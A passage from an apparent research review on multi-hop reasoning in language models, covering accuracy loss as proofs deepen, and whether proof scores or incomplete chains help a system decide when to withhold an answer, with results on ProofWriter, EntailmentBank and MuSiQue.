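| 1 | 60 | 45% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 6 | 0 | 40% | 55% | 0% | 15% |
| 6 | 60 | 30% | 35% | 0% | 0% |

The two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did better than the other two, which included Claude without its reasoning mode. Malek and colleagues attribute the failures to the accumulation of small errors, to models overlooking essential sentences among irrelevant ones, and to the difficulty of tracking how many apples each person has. Most settings had only 20 problems, so a five-point difference in those settings amounts to one problem.

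Newer models have replaced all four, but the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 also became less accurate as proofs got deeper.

A single average can hide such a decline when few of the questions need many hops. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) still uses MuSiQue's 2,417 development questions, of which 52% have two hops and only 17% have four. A model that answered 90% of the two-hop questions correctly, 85% of the three-hop questions and 60% of the four-hop questions would average 83%.

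The experiments by Malek and colleagues and by Khandelwal and Pavlick don't show whether an explicit tree would help a model that already reasons at length, because they did not compare a reasoning model's usual working with a tree of the same length. A model can also get the benefit of stating "Denmark" before looking for its capital in ordinary working, so a tree would have to add something else, such as steps that another program can check. Kwon and colleagues trained a verifier that raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, but it checked models that answered in steps, not ones that wrote a full tree.

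### When should a system withhold its answer?

Proofs might help identify wrong answers even if they don't produce more right ones. Suppose a system answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and withholds the 200 answers with the lowest proof scores. If 120 of those are wrong, 720 of the remaining 800 answers are right, and accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. But the model's direct confidence in its answers might identify just as many errors with much less computation. A fair test therefore uses each score to withhold the same number of answers and compares accuracy on the rest.

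Creswell and Shanahan's system withholds an answer when its halter never finds a sufficient conclusion. On ProofWriter, nearly all the answers it gave were correct. On EntailmentBank, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 87.5% without distractors and 83.7% with them, compared with at most 83.2% and 72.9% over all questions. On the hardest ProofWriter problems, at depth 5, it answered at most 63.4% of all questions correctly. Since it was nearly always right when it did answer, it must have withheld answers to roughly a third of these questions or more.

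These results show that an incomplete chain is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. They provide less evidence about the usefulness of a proof's score, because the halter judges whether a conclusion answers the question, not whether it follows from the facts. Creswell and Shanahan also did not compare the halter with a model's direct confidence in its answer.

Trivedi and colleagues compared a stepwise system with systems that judge the whole question at once. For each MuSiQue question, they made an unanswerable version by removing the paragraphs that contain the answer to one of its hops. The stepwise system treats a question as answerable only if it finds an answer at every hop. A system gets no credit for a pair if it misjudges whether either version is answerable.

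| Answering model | At once | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all the paragraphs | 24.0 | 32.2 |
| Selects a few paragraphs first | 34.8 | 32.2 |

Checking every hop improved the weaker model by eight points but slightly hurt the stronger one. In the SCSearch experiments, a model trained to label hypotheses directly separated true from false ones better than searching for a proof did, so these experiments also give little reason to prefer a proof's score.

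A proof's score also does little to expose a false belief when the same model rates the answer and the premises, as in Entailer. But a written chain allows some simple checks. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes a system that verifies each hop of a MuSiQue question and then applies rules to the final answer. It rejects an answer that already appears in the question, belongs to an earlier hop, or is of the wrong type, such as a name in reply to "when". A language model then checks that the answer is consistent with the verified hops. These rules would reject "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country, but not "Aarhus" if the chain stated that Aarhus is the capital of Denmark and the check on that hop had let it through.
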